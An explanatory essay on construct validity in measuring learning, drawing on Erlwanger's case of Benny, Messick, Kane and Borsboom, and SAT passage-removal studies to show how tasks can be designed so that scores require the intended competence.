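# Construct validity in measuring learning: designing tasks that can only be completed by doing the intended work

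## How a score can be earned without the competence

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of a quality that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a quality a construct. Examples include reading comprehension, anxiety, writing skill and an understanding of fractions. An examiner who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions has to rely on something visible, such as answers on a test. The answers are a proxy for understanding, and a pupil can sometimes get them right without understanding fractions. Psychologists have used the term "construct validity" since the 1950s, mostly for tests of people. Developers of AI systems now face the same difficulty when they use a system's score on a set of tasks to judge what it can do.

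Teachers want tasks that pupils can complete only by doing the intended work, so that pupils cannot finish a unit on fractions without thinking about fractions. A case study from the early 1970s describes in unusual detail how a school programme fell short of this goal.

### What Benny's tests recorded

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old whom Erlwanger called Benny. Erlwanger met him while visiting a sixth-grade class to help pupils who needed remedial teaching, which Benny did not seem to need. The class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), in which pupils worked alone through a fixed sequence of objectives and had to score 80 to 85% on a test of each one to move on. An aide checked the answers against a key and handed the work straight back, so the teacher saw little of it. Benny had used IPI since second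 grade and was in a small group who had completed more units than the rest of the class. His teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils and assumed he could not have come so far without mastering the earlier work.

Then Erlwanger asked Benny how he got his answers. Benny turned a fraction into a decimal by adding the top and bottom numbers and putting a decimal point in the sum, so 2/10 became 1.2. By the same rule 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all became 1.5, and when Erlwanger turned 4/11 upside down, Benny said it made no difference. To add fractions with different denominators, he sometimes added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, which gave 2/1 + 1/2 = 3/3 = 1. He could explain these methods and applied them consistently, but he did not know they were wrong.

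A pupil with such rules can pass partly because some of the rules give right answers on some problems. For decimals, Benny ignored the points, worked with whole numbers, and then gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the problem had in total. That is the correct procedure for multiplication, and it gave him 8 × .4 = 3.2, but he also used it for addition and got .3 + .4 = .07. On a page of multiplication problems, nobody could have told him apart from a pupil who understood place value. His rule for fractions with a common denominator was also correct. If a test on adding fractions had 20 items, 16 of them with common denominators, a pupil who got only those 16 right would score exactly 80% and move on.

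The exercises also offered alternative routes, ways to earn the score without doing the intended work. Many consisted of blanks to fill in after a model answer, and a pupil could complete some of them by copying digits from one side of the equals sign to the other. Erlwanger watched Benny trace over a model answer and then race through the rest. When the aide marked him below 80%, Benny looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. Erlwanger does not work out how many of Benny's passes came from each route.

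The marking also penalized correct answers. The key held one answer per problem, so if Benny wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2, the aide marked him wrong, though he knew he was right. According to Leatham and Winiecke's reconstruction in *The case of the Case of Benny* (2014), he concluded that a wrong mark meant a right answer in the wrong form. This helped him keep his rules even when they gave incorrect answers, and he searched instead for whatever form the key contained, which he agreed was "like a wild goose chase".

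The case covers only one boy, and Erlwanger called for research on pupils of other backgrounds and abilities. Leatham and Winiecke found 311 separate uses of the case in 253 later publications, and about a quarter of those uses supported the claim that correct answers do not imply understanding. One well-documented pupil is enough to support that claim, because it requires only that a pupil can answer correctly without understanding. Erlwanger did not collect the data needed to show how often this happens.

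### Two ways for a score to miss the construct

Benny's scores were a fair count of how many of his answers matched the key, but his teacher mistakenly read them as a sign that he understood the earlier units. A defender of IPI could argue, with some justification, that the tests did what they were meant to do, since the programme's own documents described mastery as something a pupil should be able to do, and Benny did it, at least on the day. Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, an influential 1995 article, that validity belongs to the meaning people give to a score, not to the test itself. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of the American Educational Research Association and other bodies, likewise ties validity to a particular interpretation for a particular use. Benny's 80% could therefore support the conclusion that he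 could reproduce most of these answers, but not that he was ready for the next unit.

Messick names two threats to construct validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the task leaves out important parts of the construct. A decimals test with only multiplication problems does this, since it omits the part of the subject where Benny's rule fails. Similarly, a school that judges writing skill from a single persuasive essay has no evidence about narrative or explanation, or about how the same pupil writes on a duller topic. *Tests as Measurements*, a National Academies Press chapter on tests that decide promotion and graduation, says that how far one essay result generalises depends on how strongly pupils' results on different topics and genres correlate. If they correlate weakly, one essay is poor evidence of writing skill in general, however carefully somebody grades it.

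The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. A pupil who can do the calculation but reads slowly loses marks on long word problems, so his score is too low as a measure of mathematics. Untidy handwriting can lower an essay's grade even though the grader meant to judge the argument. Messick calls such cases irrelevant difficulty. Irrelevant easiness, which was common in Benny's fill-in-the-blank exercises, makes scores too high, as when the layout of a question gives away its answer or a reading test uses a passage that some of the readers already know.

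Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on the construct. National Academies Press gives the example of an adult who reads the questions aloud to a pupil with a disability. This can be a fair accommodation in a mathematics test, where reading only gives access to the problem, but in a reading test the adult would be doing what the score is supposed to measure.

Messick holds that both threats are present in every assessment, so a designer can at best keep them small. Either can raise or lower scores. If a test omits part of the subject, for example, a pupil who is weak in that part scores too high, and one who is strong in it scores too low.

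### False passes and false fails

For a pass-or-fail decision, these distortions end in one of two errors. A false pass is success without the competence. A false fail is failure despite it. Each has a rate, and the denominators matter: the false-pass rate is the share of people without the competence who pass, and the false-fail rate is the share of people with the competence who fail. (Competence usually comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide where "competent" begins before either rate means anything.)

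The requirement that a task "can only be completed by doing the intended work" sets the false-pass rate at zero but places no limit on false fails. An impossible task would meet this requirement, since nobody could complete it.

Designers rarely go that far, but they often accept more of one error to reduce the other. The simplest way is to move the pass mark. In a hypothetical class, competent pupils average 75 points and the others 55, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Because the groups' scores overlap, any pass mark within the overlap misclassifies some pupils. With a pass mark of 65, about 16% of the competent pupils fail and about 16% of the others pass. Raising it to 70 cuts the share of the others who pass to about 7%, but 31% of the competent pupils then fail. At 75, only about 2% of the others pass, but half of the competent pupils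 fail.

Blocking a way to earn a score without the competence can create the same problem. If Benny's teacher had required a written explanation beside every answer, he would have had a much harder time passing with his rules. A child who understood fractions but wrote badly would also have had a harder time, because the requirement tests writing as well as mathematics.

But the trade-off holds only for a given task, and a better task can reduce both errors. An IPI test that accepted 2/4 as well as 1/2 would have produced fewer undeserved wrong marks, and one with more sums with unlike denominators would have caught more faulty rules. In the invented class, a task that put the two averages 30 points apart instead of 20, with the pass mark halfway between them, would cut both error rates from 16% to about 7%. Moving the pass mark is easy, which may be why people try it first.

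What an employer, or the teacher of the next course, can infer from a pass depends on the two error rates and on how common the competence is. In another invented example, 60% of 1,000 students are competent. Of the competent students, 95% pass, and of the others, 20% pass. Then a new aid, perhaps a leaked set of answers or a generative AI system, raises the false-pass rate to 90%, while the competent students pass as often as before.

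| | Competent students who pass (of 600) | Other students who pass (of 400) | All passes | Share of passes that are competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid | 570 | 80 | 650 | 88% |
| With the aid | 570 | 360 | 930 | 61% |

The formula behind the last column is c(1 − f) / [c(1 − f) + (1 − c)p], where c is the share of students who are competent, f is the false-fail rate and p is the false-pass rate. Before the aid, a pass raised the probability that a student was competent from 60% to 88%. With the aid, a pass raises it only to 61%, because students without the competence pass almost as often (90%) as students who have it (95%).

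The 88% does not carry over to other classes either. If only 20% of students are competent and the original error rates hold, 190 competent students pass alongside 160 others, so only 54% of those who pass are competent. A pass on a well-tried test can therefore be much weaker evidence of competence when the test is given to a weaker group.

The loss is also easy to miss. In the example, the pass rate rises from 65% to 93%, and a head teacher who saw only that figure might credit the teaching. Excellent teaching would have had the same effect, since with the original error rates, a class in which about 97% of students were competent would also have a 93% pass rate. To tell the two apart, someone has to assess the same students again using a method that the aid does not affect. Erlwanger's interviews with Benny provided this kind of check.

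### Consistent scores that mislead

One of the first things examiners check in a test is reliability, the consistency of scores across occasions, tasks or graders. According to National Academies Press, a test is highly reliable if a student who takes it twice gets nearly the same score both times. A score that varies at random cannot be a good measure of anything stable, but consistency doesn't show what the score measures. Benny's case also illustrates this. Erlwanger worked with him on decimals and fractions twice a week for eight weeks. When Erlwanger came back five weeks later and asked again for .3 + .4, Benny again answered .07, which made the question a very reliable measure of his rule.

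A test can be reliable even when an irrelevant skill accounts for much of the variation in its scores. Suppose that students' scores on a mathematics test vary for three uncorrelated reasons. Mathematical competence, the construct, accounts for 40% of the variance (the usual statistical measure of how much scores differ), a stable but irrelevant skill such as fast reading accounts for 35%, and random error accounts for the remaining 25%. Reliability is the share of variance that would repeat on a second sitting. Fast readers would keep their advantage, so reliability is 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75. The correlation between the score and the construct is the square root of the construct's share, √0.40, or about 0.63. Messick calls the variance from such an irrelevant skill "excess reliable variance".

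The examiner could improve the test in two ways. One is to make it much longer, until random error almost disappears. Reliability then approaches 1.00, but scores still depend on reading skill, so their correlation with the construct rises only to √(0.40/0.75), about 0.73. The other is to rewrite the questions in plain language so that reading speed no longer matters, leaving the random error unchanged. The correlation with the construct then rises to √(0.40/0.65), about 0.78, but reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.62, because differences in reading skill had been part of what made the scores consistent. An examiner who chose between the two versions by reliability would therefore pick the one that measures the construct less well.

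The usual ways of estimating reliability do little to expose the problem. Examiners compare results from two occasions, two parallel forms of the test, or different items within one form. If every form and item is written in the same dense prose, fast readers do well on all of them, and the consistent results look like good measurement.

The example also assumes that somebody has declared the second skill irrelevant, a judgment that Messick points out is often contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might count as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American mathematics teachers' standards of 1989 treated it as part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Suppose the 35% came from that skill instead of from reading speed. The same scores would correlate 0.63 with the intended construct if that construct is mathematical knowledge alone, and √0.75, or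 about 0.87, if it is knowledge and communication combined in the proportions in which the test mixes them.

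## Stating what the score is meant to show

The same mathematics scores can measure one construct well and another badly, so a designer has to decide what the scores should show before anyone can judge the test. The designer does this by writing, for the people who will act on the scores, a claim about what someone with a given score can do.

In a hypothetical first-year statistics course, the teachers want students to be able to judge whether a study supports a causal claim. Students who pass the final exam go straight into a second-year research methods course, while those who fail take a six-week refresher first.

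### A claim that could turn out to be false

The teachers might begin with the claim "students understand causation". No exam result could show this to be false, because "understand" covers too much. A student who can recite "correlation is not causation" understands causation in one sense, and so does a student who can define a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Either student might still be unable to tell a sound study from a bad one.

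A more useful claim would read:

> Students who pass can judge from a one-page summary of an unfamiliar study whether its design supports the author's causal claim. If it does not, they can name the most serious rival explanation. They can do this alone and without notes for experiments and observational studies in health, education and economics. They get at least eight in ten such summaries right, so the research methods teachers can admit them without a refresher.

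This claim would be false if many students who passed went on to dismiss a well-run randomised trial because "correlation is not causation". It doesn't include calculating a regression, so the designer should make sure that a student who can't calculate one can still pass. Its last sentence identifies who will use the result and for what decision. A hospital hiring junior analysts would need a different sentence there, and probably different evidence.

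*Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) reviews the theory up to that point and recommends organising the evidence around what a testing practice claims to do. Shepard argues that researchers who begin with the general meaning of the scores typically never examine the consequences of using them.

### Sample, predictor or ability

The teachers can read the exam result as a sample of a defined body of work, a predictor of something later, or a sign of an underlying ability. Each reading requires different evidence. American psychologists wrote these distinctions into their first testing standards in 1954, and two members of the committee, Cronbach and Meehl, explained them at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

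If the exam is a sample, the teachers have to define what it samples. They might list the twelve combinations of four study designs and three subject areas, and choose exam summaries systematically from all twelve instead of using whichever studies were easiest to find. The evidence for treating the exam as a sample is then mostly an argument that the list is right and the selection is fair. The list should also describe what students do, such as "spots a confounder that the author has not mentioned", instead of only naming topics such as "confounding". Shepard traces this point to Ralph Tyler's work on achievement tests in the 1930s.

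A predictor doesn't have to resemble what it predicts. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because the scores predict something he does care about. To interpret exam scores as predictions, the statistics teachers need later results, such as marks in research methods. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* reports that the earliest writers reduced validity to a single correlation of this kind, and Shepard quotes one psychologist who wrote in 1946 that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates". But two measures can correlate for a bad reason. Shepard cites a case in which arm length was related to packing speed on an assembly line only because the examiners had seated people at an arbitrary distance from the materials. Marks in the statistics exam and in research methods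 might likewise agree because both sets of graders favour fluent English.

The most ambitious reading of the score is that it reflects an ability students would also show elsewhere. Cronbach and Meehl say that researchers need construct validation whenever they accept no later result or list of content as fully defining the quality they want to measure. Their examples include the "ability to plan experiments", which is close to the aim of the statistics course. To support this reading, the evidence has to rule out other explanations of a high score. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test called Interpretation of Data, on which scores depended partly on reasoning but also strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question. The statistics exam could have the same fault, because a student who is cautious by temperament and doubts every causal claim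 will be right about every weak study.

In 1993, Shepard reported considerable agreement that different kinds of test do not have separate kinds of validity, and that every use of a test needs evidence from several sources. The teachers' claim combines all three readings. In it, they describe a domain, predict that students will cope in research methods, and imply, with the words "have not seen before", an ability that extends beyond the examples from class. Separating the readings still helps with planning, because teachers who can't wait a year for later marks will know which part of their claim has no support yet.

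### Deciding which aids to permit

The claim also determines which aids students may use. Shepard quotes Cronbach's later statement that one validates "an interpretation of data arising from a specified procedure", and the procedure includes the testing conditions. An exam with notes and the same exam without notes are different procedures and can support different claims.

Messick does not discuss calculators or AI, but his reasoning about which influences on a score are relevant leads to a rule for such aids. The designer lists the steps in the task and asks which ones an aid would do for the student. If the teachers claim that students can do that step themselves, the designer should forbid the aid, since it would produce false passes. If they make no such claim, the designer should permit the aid and make sure everyone has it, because without it some students would fail for an irrelevant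 reason.

| Aid | What it does for the student | Do the teachers claim students can do this themselves? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Works out the difference between two groups' results | No | Permit and supply |
| Bilingual dictionary | Translates everyday words in the summary | No | Permit and supply |
| Checklist of common flaws in studies | Reminds the student what to look for | Yes | Forbid |
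| Generative AI system | Can judge the study and write the answer | Yes | Forbid |

The checklist is the least obvious case, because whether to provide one depends on the decision the score will be used for. Professional reviewers use checklists, so an exam that selected people to review trials with a standard checklist beside them would be artificial without one. But students in research methods will have to remember what to look for, and the teachers are claiming partly that they can, so this exam should not provide a checklist.

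People make a similar argument about AI, that graduates will always have it to hand. If the teachers accept this and permit an AI system in the exam, they can't go on claiming that students can do the work alone. They should change the claim to "can judge studies with the help of an AI system", which is a reasonable thing to want to know. But suppose the system alone would get five summaries out of six right. A student who hands in its answers also gets five, and the score shows only that the student had access to it. The teachers would therefore need a different exam that measures what the student adds, for example by including summaries on which the system goes wrong.

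### Four accounts of validity

Even with a clear claim, the teachers need some idea of what would make it valid. The four most influential answers differ in what the designer must produce.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a theory, which they call a nomological network. This is an interlocking set of laws that connect constructs to one another and to observable things. At least some of the laws must involve observations, so that the network yields testable predictions. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after the students are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test therefore predicts sweating, but it might do so by measuring either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The researcher then finds that the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing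 anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

The statistics teachers could likewise predict, for instance, that scores will rise after practice in criticising studies and will be only weakly related to vocabulary. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the exam, the other measure or the theory, and a single correlation won't show which.

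Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's laws were vague and its networks incomplete. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, reports relative consensus that nobody has since found such law-like networks in education or the social sciences. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, blames researchers more than the idea. He argues that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

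Messick kept the emphasis on theory but brought all the evidence under one overall judgment. He lists six aspects: coverage of the content, whether people use the intended reasoning, whether the scoring fits the structure of the construct, whether results hold across tasks and groups, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using them. Designers easily forget the scoring. With an ordinary total, a student can make up for very poor work on observational studies with excellent work on experiments. If the competence requires both, teachers should set a minimum for each, however good the individual questions are. The drawback of Messick's account is its size. Shepard complains that his main statement runs to 100 dense pages, and that practitioners take the usual warning that validation never ends as permission to stop with incomplete evidence.

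Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a way to limit the work of validation. The designer first sets out the reasoning that leads from people's answers to the decision, which Kane calls the interpretation/use argument, and then checks whether each step is plausible. Modest claims need less evidence. Hathcoat gives the example of 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. If the scores only indicate achievement in one course, it may be enough to show that the questions match the course objectives. Administrators need much stronger evidence to treat the scores as a measure of statistical aptitude or use them to place students in academic programmes. However, a designer can write an argument that is merely convenient. Messick warned that such an argument may be incomplete or off target, and offered his six aspects of construct validity as a way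 to check for gaps.

In the fourth and far shorter account, *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and "variations in the attribute causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes". They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the answers rather than how it relates to other attributes. Hathcoat describes their example, a task in which children predict whether a balance scale will tip. Developmental psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different stages. Each strategy fails on particular problems, so researchers can check whether children's answers match the predicted patterns.

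The statistics teachers could do this too. Suppose one summary describes a large, well-run randomised trial, another describes a large observational study with an obvious confounder, and a third describes a small trial in which half of one group dropped out. Only the first supports its author's causal claim.

| How the student decides | Large sound trial | Large observational study | Small trial with dropouts | Right answers |
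|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the design | Supported | Not supported | Not supported | 3 |
| Trusts large samples | Supported | Supported | Not supported | 2 |
| Trusts any experiment | Supported | Not supported | Supported | 2 |
| Rejects every causal claim | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | 2 |

Each faulty rule earns two marks out of three, so we can distinguish the rules by the pattern of answers but not by the total. Like Benny, these students would score points with rules that happen to work on most of the problems.

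### Kane's chain for the statistics course

Kane's approach is the most practical of the four for a teacher, because it shows where to look for trouble. Suppose the exam contains six summaries and a student needs five right to pass. To get from a student's answers to a place in research methods, the teachers have to make four inferences:

1. **Scoring:** The student's written answers deserve five marks out of six. This fails if graders reward confident prose, or if the answer key is wrong.
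2. **Generalisation:** A student who gets five of these six right would get at least eight in ten right across all summaries of the kind described in the claim.
3. **Extrapolation:** A student who can judge summaries in an exam can also judge the full articles in research methods.
4. **Decision:** A student with this ability should skip the refresher.

Six summaries are a weak basis for generalising. If a student's chance of success is the same on every summary and one answer doesn't affect another, a student who would get 60% right in the long run has a 23% chance of passing. A student who would get 80% right, and so meets the standard, has only a 66% chance. The teachers can improve this by setting more summaries. With twelve summaries and a pass mark of nine, the weaker student's chance stays at about 23% and the stronger student's rises to 79%.

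Extrapolation is the weakest step, and more questions of the same kind won't strengthen it. The examiners wrote the summaries, so the details that matter are all on one page, and they tell students to question the author's claim. In research methods, the student will read a twenty-page article in which the author sounds sure of the result and mentions the dropouts in a footnote. Nobody will ask whether the design supports the conclusion. Noticing that there is something to ask is a large part of the competence, and the examiners have already done it for the student.

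The teachers could test this link by giving students a full article in another class some weeks later, asking them to recommend a policy, and counting how many raise the problem with the design unprompted. If they can't run this check, they could narrow the claim to what students can do when asked to evaluate a summary. The research methods teachers might reasonably decide that the narrower claim isn't enough to justify skipping the refresher.

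### Does validity belong to the test or to its interpretation?

Kane and Shepard share Messick's view that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, so the statistics exam could be valid as a measure of how well students judge short summaries but not of their aptitude for statistics. Messick adds that scores depend on the people and the setting as well as the questions. If half the class has already discussed the six studies in a seminar, the exam no longer measures the same thing for those students.

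Borsboom and colleagues can accept most of this, and to that extent the disagreement is about wording. Their definition is about validity for measuring a particular attribute, so they too can call the exam valid for one attribute and invalid for another. They can also say that something else produces the seminar group's scores.

Researchers still disagree over whether a valid score must measure an attribute that exists. On Kane's account, a score can be valid as a predictor even if no single attribute lies behind it. Borsboom and colleagues reject this, and also hold that whether a test is valid does not depend on what anyone has shown. On their view, as Hathcoat explains, a test can be valid before anyone has evidence for it, and invalid despite evidence that looks strong. This fits how people talk about Benny. His teacher had years of results to go on, yet most people would say that the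 tests never measured his understanding, not that they stopped measuring it when Erlwanger interviewed him. A follower of Kane would answer that the teacher's interpretation was weak all along, because nobody had checked the obvious alternative.

The causal account is harder to put into practice. Hathcoat notes that Borsboom has given few details of how to establish that an attribute causes the scores, and that different statistical models can fit the same data equally well. The account also poses a problem for teachers, because the skill of judging causal claims may be a collection of separately learned habits with no single attribute behind them. On a strict reading, the exam would then not be a valid measure of "causal judgment", though it could still be useful to the research methods staff.

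The interpretation view is the safer default for a designer. It means attaching a claim to every use of the scores and checking again when somebody finds a new use. The causal view becomes important when the designer claims that the scores measure an ability, because somebody then has to find out how students arrive at their answers, as well as whether the scores correlate with the right things. The two views are compatible because, as Hathcoat points out, someone who follows Kane can adopt the causal claim as one of the interpretations to test.

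### Are the consequences part of validity?

The other dispute is about the consequences of the decision. Messick counts consequences as part of validity, but a bad outcome counts against the use of a test only if a flaw in the test caused it. Suppose that most of the students sent to the refresher speak English as a second language. If they were sent there because the summaries were needlessly hard to read, the exam is less valid. But if they had learned less statistics at school, the exam measured them correctly, and the school or university has a policy problem to solve.

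Shepard puts more weight on the decision itself. Her main example is the school readiness test, which some schools used to decide which children should wait a year before starting regular kindergarten. Justifying that decision requires evidence that low-scoring children do better after the extra year than they would have without it. A correlation between readiness scores and later school performance does not show this. The available comparative studies found no academic benefit and some emotional harm, but people in the field treated them as research on school programmes rather than as evidence about the tests.

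On the opposing side, W. James Popham, an American testing specialist, argued in the 1990s that consequences deserve study but under a name other than validity. *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (Cizek, 2015), on the same side, argues that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it, and that the confusion has held back both theory and practice. This argument can be applied to the readiness tests. A test might rank children's readiness perfectly while the extra year does them no good. Calling that test invalid would lead its designers to rewrite the questions, when it is the programme that needs to change. Borsboom and colleagues' definition also leaves consequences out.

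Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition in the *Standards*, which treats interpretation and use as one idea. The two are hard to separate in her earlier example, because "not ready" is already advice to wait, and a school that didn't want such advice would have little reason to give the test. There is also a practical worry that if validity excludes the effects of a decision, a publisher can truthfully call a test valid when nobody has checked whether acting on the scores helps anyone. Cizek replies that users should also have to defend what they do with scores, but he thinks this requires different methods.

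Both sides would therefore want to know whether the refresher works, but they disagree about who should find out and what to call the result. If consequences are part of validity, the statistics teachers cannot finish validating their exam without that evidence. Otherwise, they can report on the exam alone, but the department has to make somebody else responsible for evaluating the refresher, or the question will probably go unanswered. One way to answer it is to compare students who narrowly failed the exam with those who narrowly passed, since the two groups are otherwise much alike. If the refresher works, the students who took it should do better in research methods than those who narrowly passed, or at least no worse.

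## Designing tasks that require the intended work

Once the statistics teachers have settled what a pass should show, they need an exam that gives evidence for it. They could use evidence-centred design, a method that Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. The designer first decides what to claim about a student, then what the student would have to do to support the claim, and only then what situation would lead the student to do it. The teachers would therefore leave collecting interesting studies and writing questions about them until last, though that may seem the obvious place to start. In *On the structure of educational assessments*, Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond (2003) wanted a framework for new kinds of assessment that familiar test formats suit poorly, but they consider it equally suitable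 for analysing existing tests.

### From the claim to a task

The method has three main parts. In *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, Mislevy and Riconscente match each part to a question: the student model covers what the designer is measuring, the evidence model covers how to measure it, and the task model covers where to measure it.

The student model lists the qualities the designer wants to draw conclusions about. The statistics teachers divide their claim about students into two abilities: deciding whether a study's design supports the author's causal claim, and naming the most serious rival explanation if it does not. They keep separate records for experiments and observational studies because a student may be good with one and poor with the other. They leave out arithmetic, medical knowledge and good prose, so weakness in any of these should not lower a student's score.

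The evidence model connects what students do to those qualities. In *Leverage Points for Improving Educational Assessment*, Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues divide it into an evaluative part, for judging each piece of work, and a statistical part, for combining the judgments into a conclusion about the student. For the evaluative part, the teachers have to think of something that a competent student would write and others would not. A strong sign is that the student points to how these particular people came to be in these particular groups and explains how that could have produced the result. If the study is sound, the student can instead name the design feature that rules out the most obvious rival explanation. A verdict of "supported" or "not supported" is not enough alone, because guessing would get half of them right. "There may be confounders" is not enough either, because it is true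 of nearly every observational study.

Requiring a good reason as well as the right verdict makes success stronger evidence of competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of students are competent, and that competent students give the right verdict 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. One right verdict then raises the probability that a student is competent from 60% to 73%. If students must also give a good reason, perhaps 80% of the competent students and 10% of the others succeed, and one success raises the probability to 92%. However, competent students now fail on a given summary twice as often, so the teachers shouldn't let much depend on any single summary.

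The task model describes the situations that will draw out this behaviour, including which features are fixed and which vary. Every summary must include the author's causal claim, the result, and how people came to be in each group. The subject, sample size, type of design and kind of flaw should vary, and about half of the studies should be sound. Sample size should be unrelated to soundness, or students who simply trust large samples will do well.

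With these specifications in hand, the teachers write a summary of an imaginary study:

> A supermarket chain has 1,800 cashiers. Managers offered all of them a free one-day course on handling complaints, and 600 signed up and attended. Over the following year, 8% of the cashiers who had taken the course left the company, compared with 20% of the others. The two groups were similar in age, pay and length of service. The chain's analyst concludes that the course makes cashiers more likely to stay.

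The best answer is that cashiers who already meant to leave had little reason to sign up, so fewer people in the course group would have left even if the course had done nothing. "The sample is too small" is wrong, and so is "they might have been older", because the analyst checked. To find the answer, a student has to think about who would volunteer for such a course.

The teachers write a second version in which so many cashiers signed up that managers drew 600 names by lot. Everyone drawn attended, and the analyst compared them with the applicants who were not drawn. The results stay the same, but the design now supports the conclusion. A student who understands the problem should give different verdicts on the two versions.

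### Routes around the work

A student could still earn the marks without thinking about who volunteers. The teachers can look for ways around the intended work by asking how someone who had never understood the course might get each mark. They can block most of the ones they find, but each change reduces the task's realism, fairness or coverage of the subject.

| Route | How it earns marks on this exam | Change that closes it | What the change costs |
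|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a practised example | The student discussed this study, or a close copy, in a seminar | Write new studies for every exam | Fairness: a new setting favours students who happen to know it, and difficulty varies from year to year |
| Using cues in the wording | Only the weak studies contain "proves", and only the sound ones contain "by lot" | Keep the tone the same, and include flawed experiments and sound observational studies | Realism: real authors do oversell weak results, and careful readers learn to notice |
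| Eliminating options | Three of the four rival explanations on offer are silly | Have students write their own | Coverage: writing takes longer, so the exam has room for fewer studies |
| Copying a template | "Age or income may explain the result" fits almost any observational study | Rule out the usual suspects in the summary, and give credit only for reasons that fit the study | Coverage: students rarely meet a study in which age or income really is the problem |
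| Getting help from others | A neighbour or a friend with a phone supplies the answer | Supervise the exam and give neighbours different versions | Realism: analysts consult colleagues. Fairness: a fixed room and hour suit some students better than others |

Preventing one shortcut can create another. When the teachers replace multiple-choice options with written answers, students can no longer eliminate the silly options, but they can write a memorised sentence about age and income, which was useless when they only had to tick a box. Written answers also put weak writers at a disadvantage, as written explanations would have done in Benny's class.

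An easier fix is to replace the silly options with wrong explanations that students gave in earlier years. "The cashiers who took the course were older" would tempt someone who knows what a confounder is but hasn't read the summary carefully. The exam stays quick, and the teachers can learn something about how students think from their wrong choices. However, a student might still recognise a good rival explanation in a list without being able to come up with one alone. The teachers claim that students can name one, so they should probably use written answers for this exam, even though those take longer.

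### Taking away what the work needs

Designers are poor judges of whether their own tasks require the intended work, because they know the intended solution and tend to assume the task calls for it. They can check with the removal test, in which they withhold the information that the intended work needs, give the rest to people like the examinees, and see whether those people still succeed.

For the cashier task, the teachers would delete the sentences about who attended and how the groups compared, leaving the result and the analyst's conclusion. If they do the same to every summary and half of the studies are sound, people should get about half of the verdicts right. If people get 70% right instead, something in the remaining text must reveal the answers. Perhaps all the studies with spectacular results are flawed.

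Researchers have used this test most thoroughly on reading exams, where the passage is easy to remove. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, gave college students reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better, and the questions that examinees normally found hard tended to be hard for these students too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading task "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension".

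In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, an ETS report, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students in eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the revised SAT of 1994, but without the passages. According to Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, these 350 students beat chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had taken the new test in trials with the passages. The gap was as large as 21 percentage points on some questions, which is still small if the passage is supposed to supply the answer. But the comparison probably understates what the passages contributed, since the 350 were able students who might well have outscored the larger group if both had read them.

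Afterwards, the students most often said that they had chosen answers consistent with the other questions in the set, or had worked out the theme of the missing passage from all the questions and options. These strategies also worked best. As an invented example, if one question is about why the author admires a ship's captain, a student can reject any option in the next question that describes the captain as a coward.

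Freedle and Kostin (1996), also from ETS, defended the SAT reading test in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* by pointing to these shared clues. They found that the more questions a set contained, the more of them people guessed correctly without the passage. In sets with more shared clues, performance on a question with the passage also correlated more strongly with performance without it. Freedle and Kostin explain that examinees look for a theme that ties everything together whether or not they have the passage, and that doing so is part of comprehension. They concluded that the SAT reading test was "probably" consistent with a valid one.

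This is a good reply to half of the criticism. Someone who reads well should also be good at reconstructing a text from fragments, so a correlation between scores with and without the passage doesn't show that the test measures something other than reading. Yet in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, their answer to an earlier commentary by Freedle and Kostin, Katz's group treated this correlation as a more important finding than the fact that people could answer without the passages.

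A student who works out the captain's character from the next question has used some verbal skill but has not understood the passage. Points earned this way are misleading if a college takes the score to mean "can understand a text of this difficulty", though they matter less if it takes the score as a measure of general verbal reasoning. The problem remained after the test was revised in 1994. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, which covers two forms of the revised test, again found that students scored far above chance without the passages, and it classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

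Neither side could show what examinees do when they have the passage in front of them. Examinees who can answer the questions without reading the passage may still read it. In Powers and Wilson's questionnaire, half of the students thought that answering without reading might help if time was short, but most recommended reading the passages.

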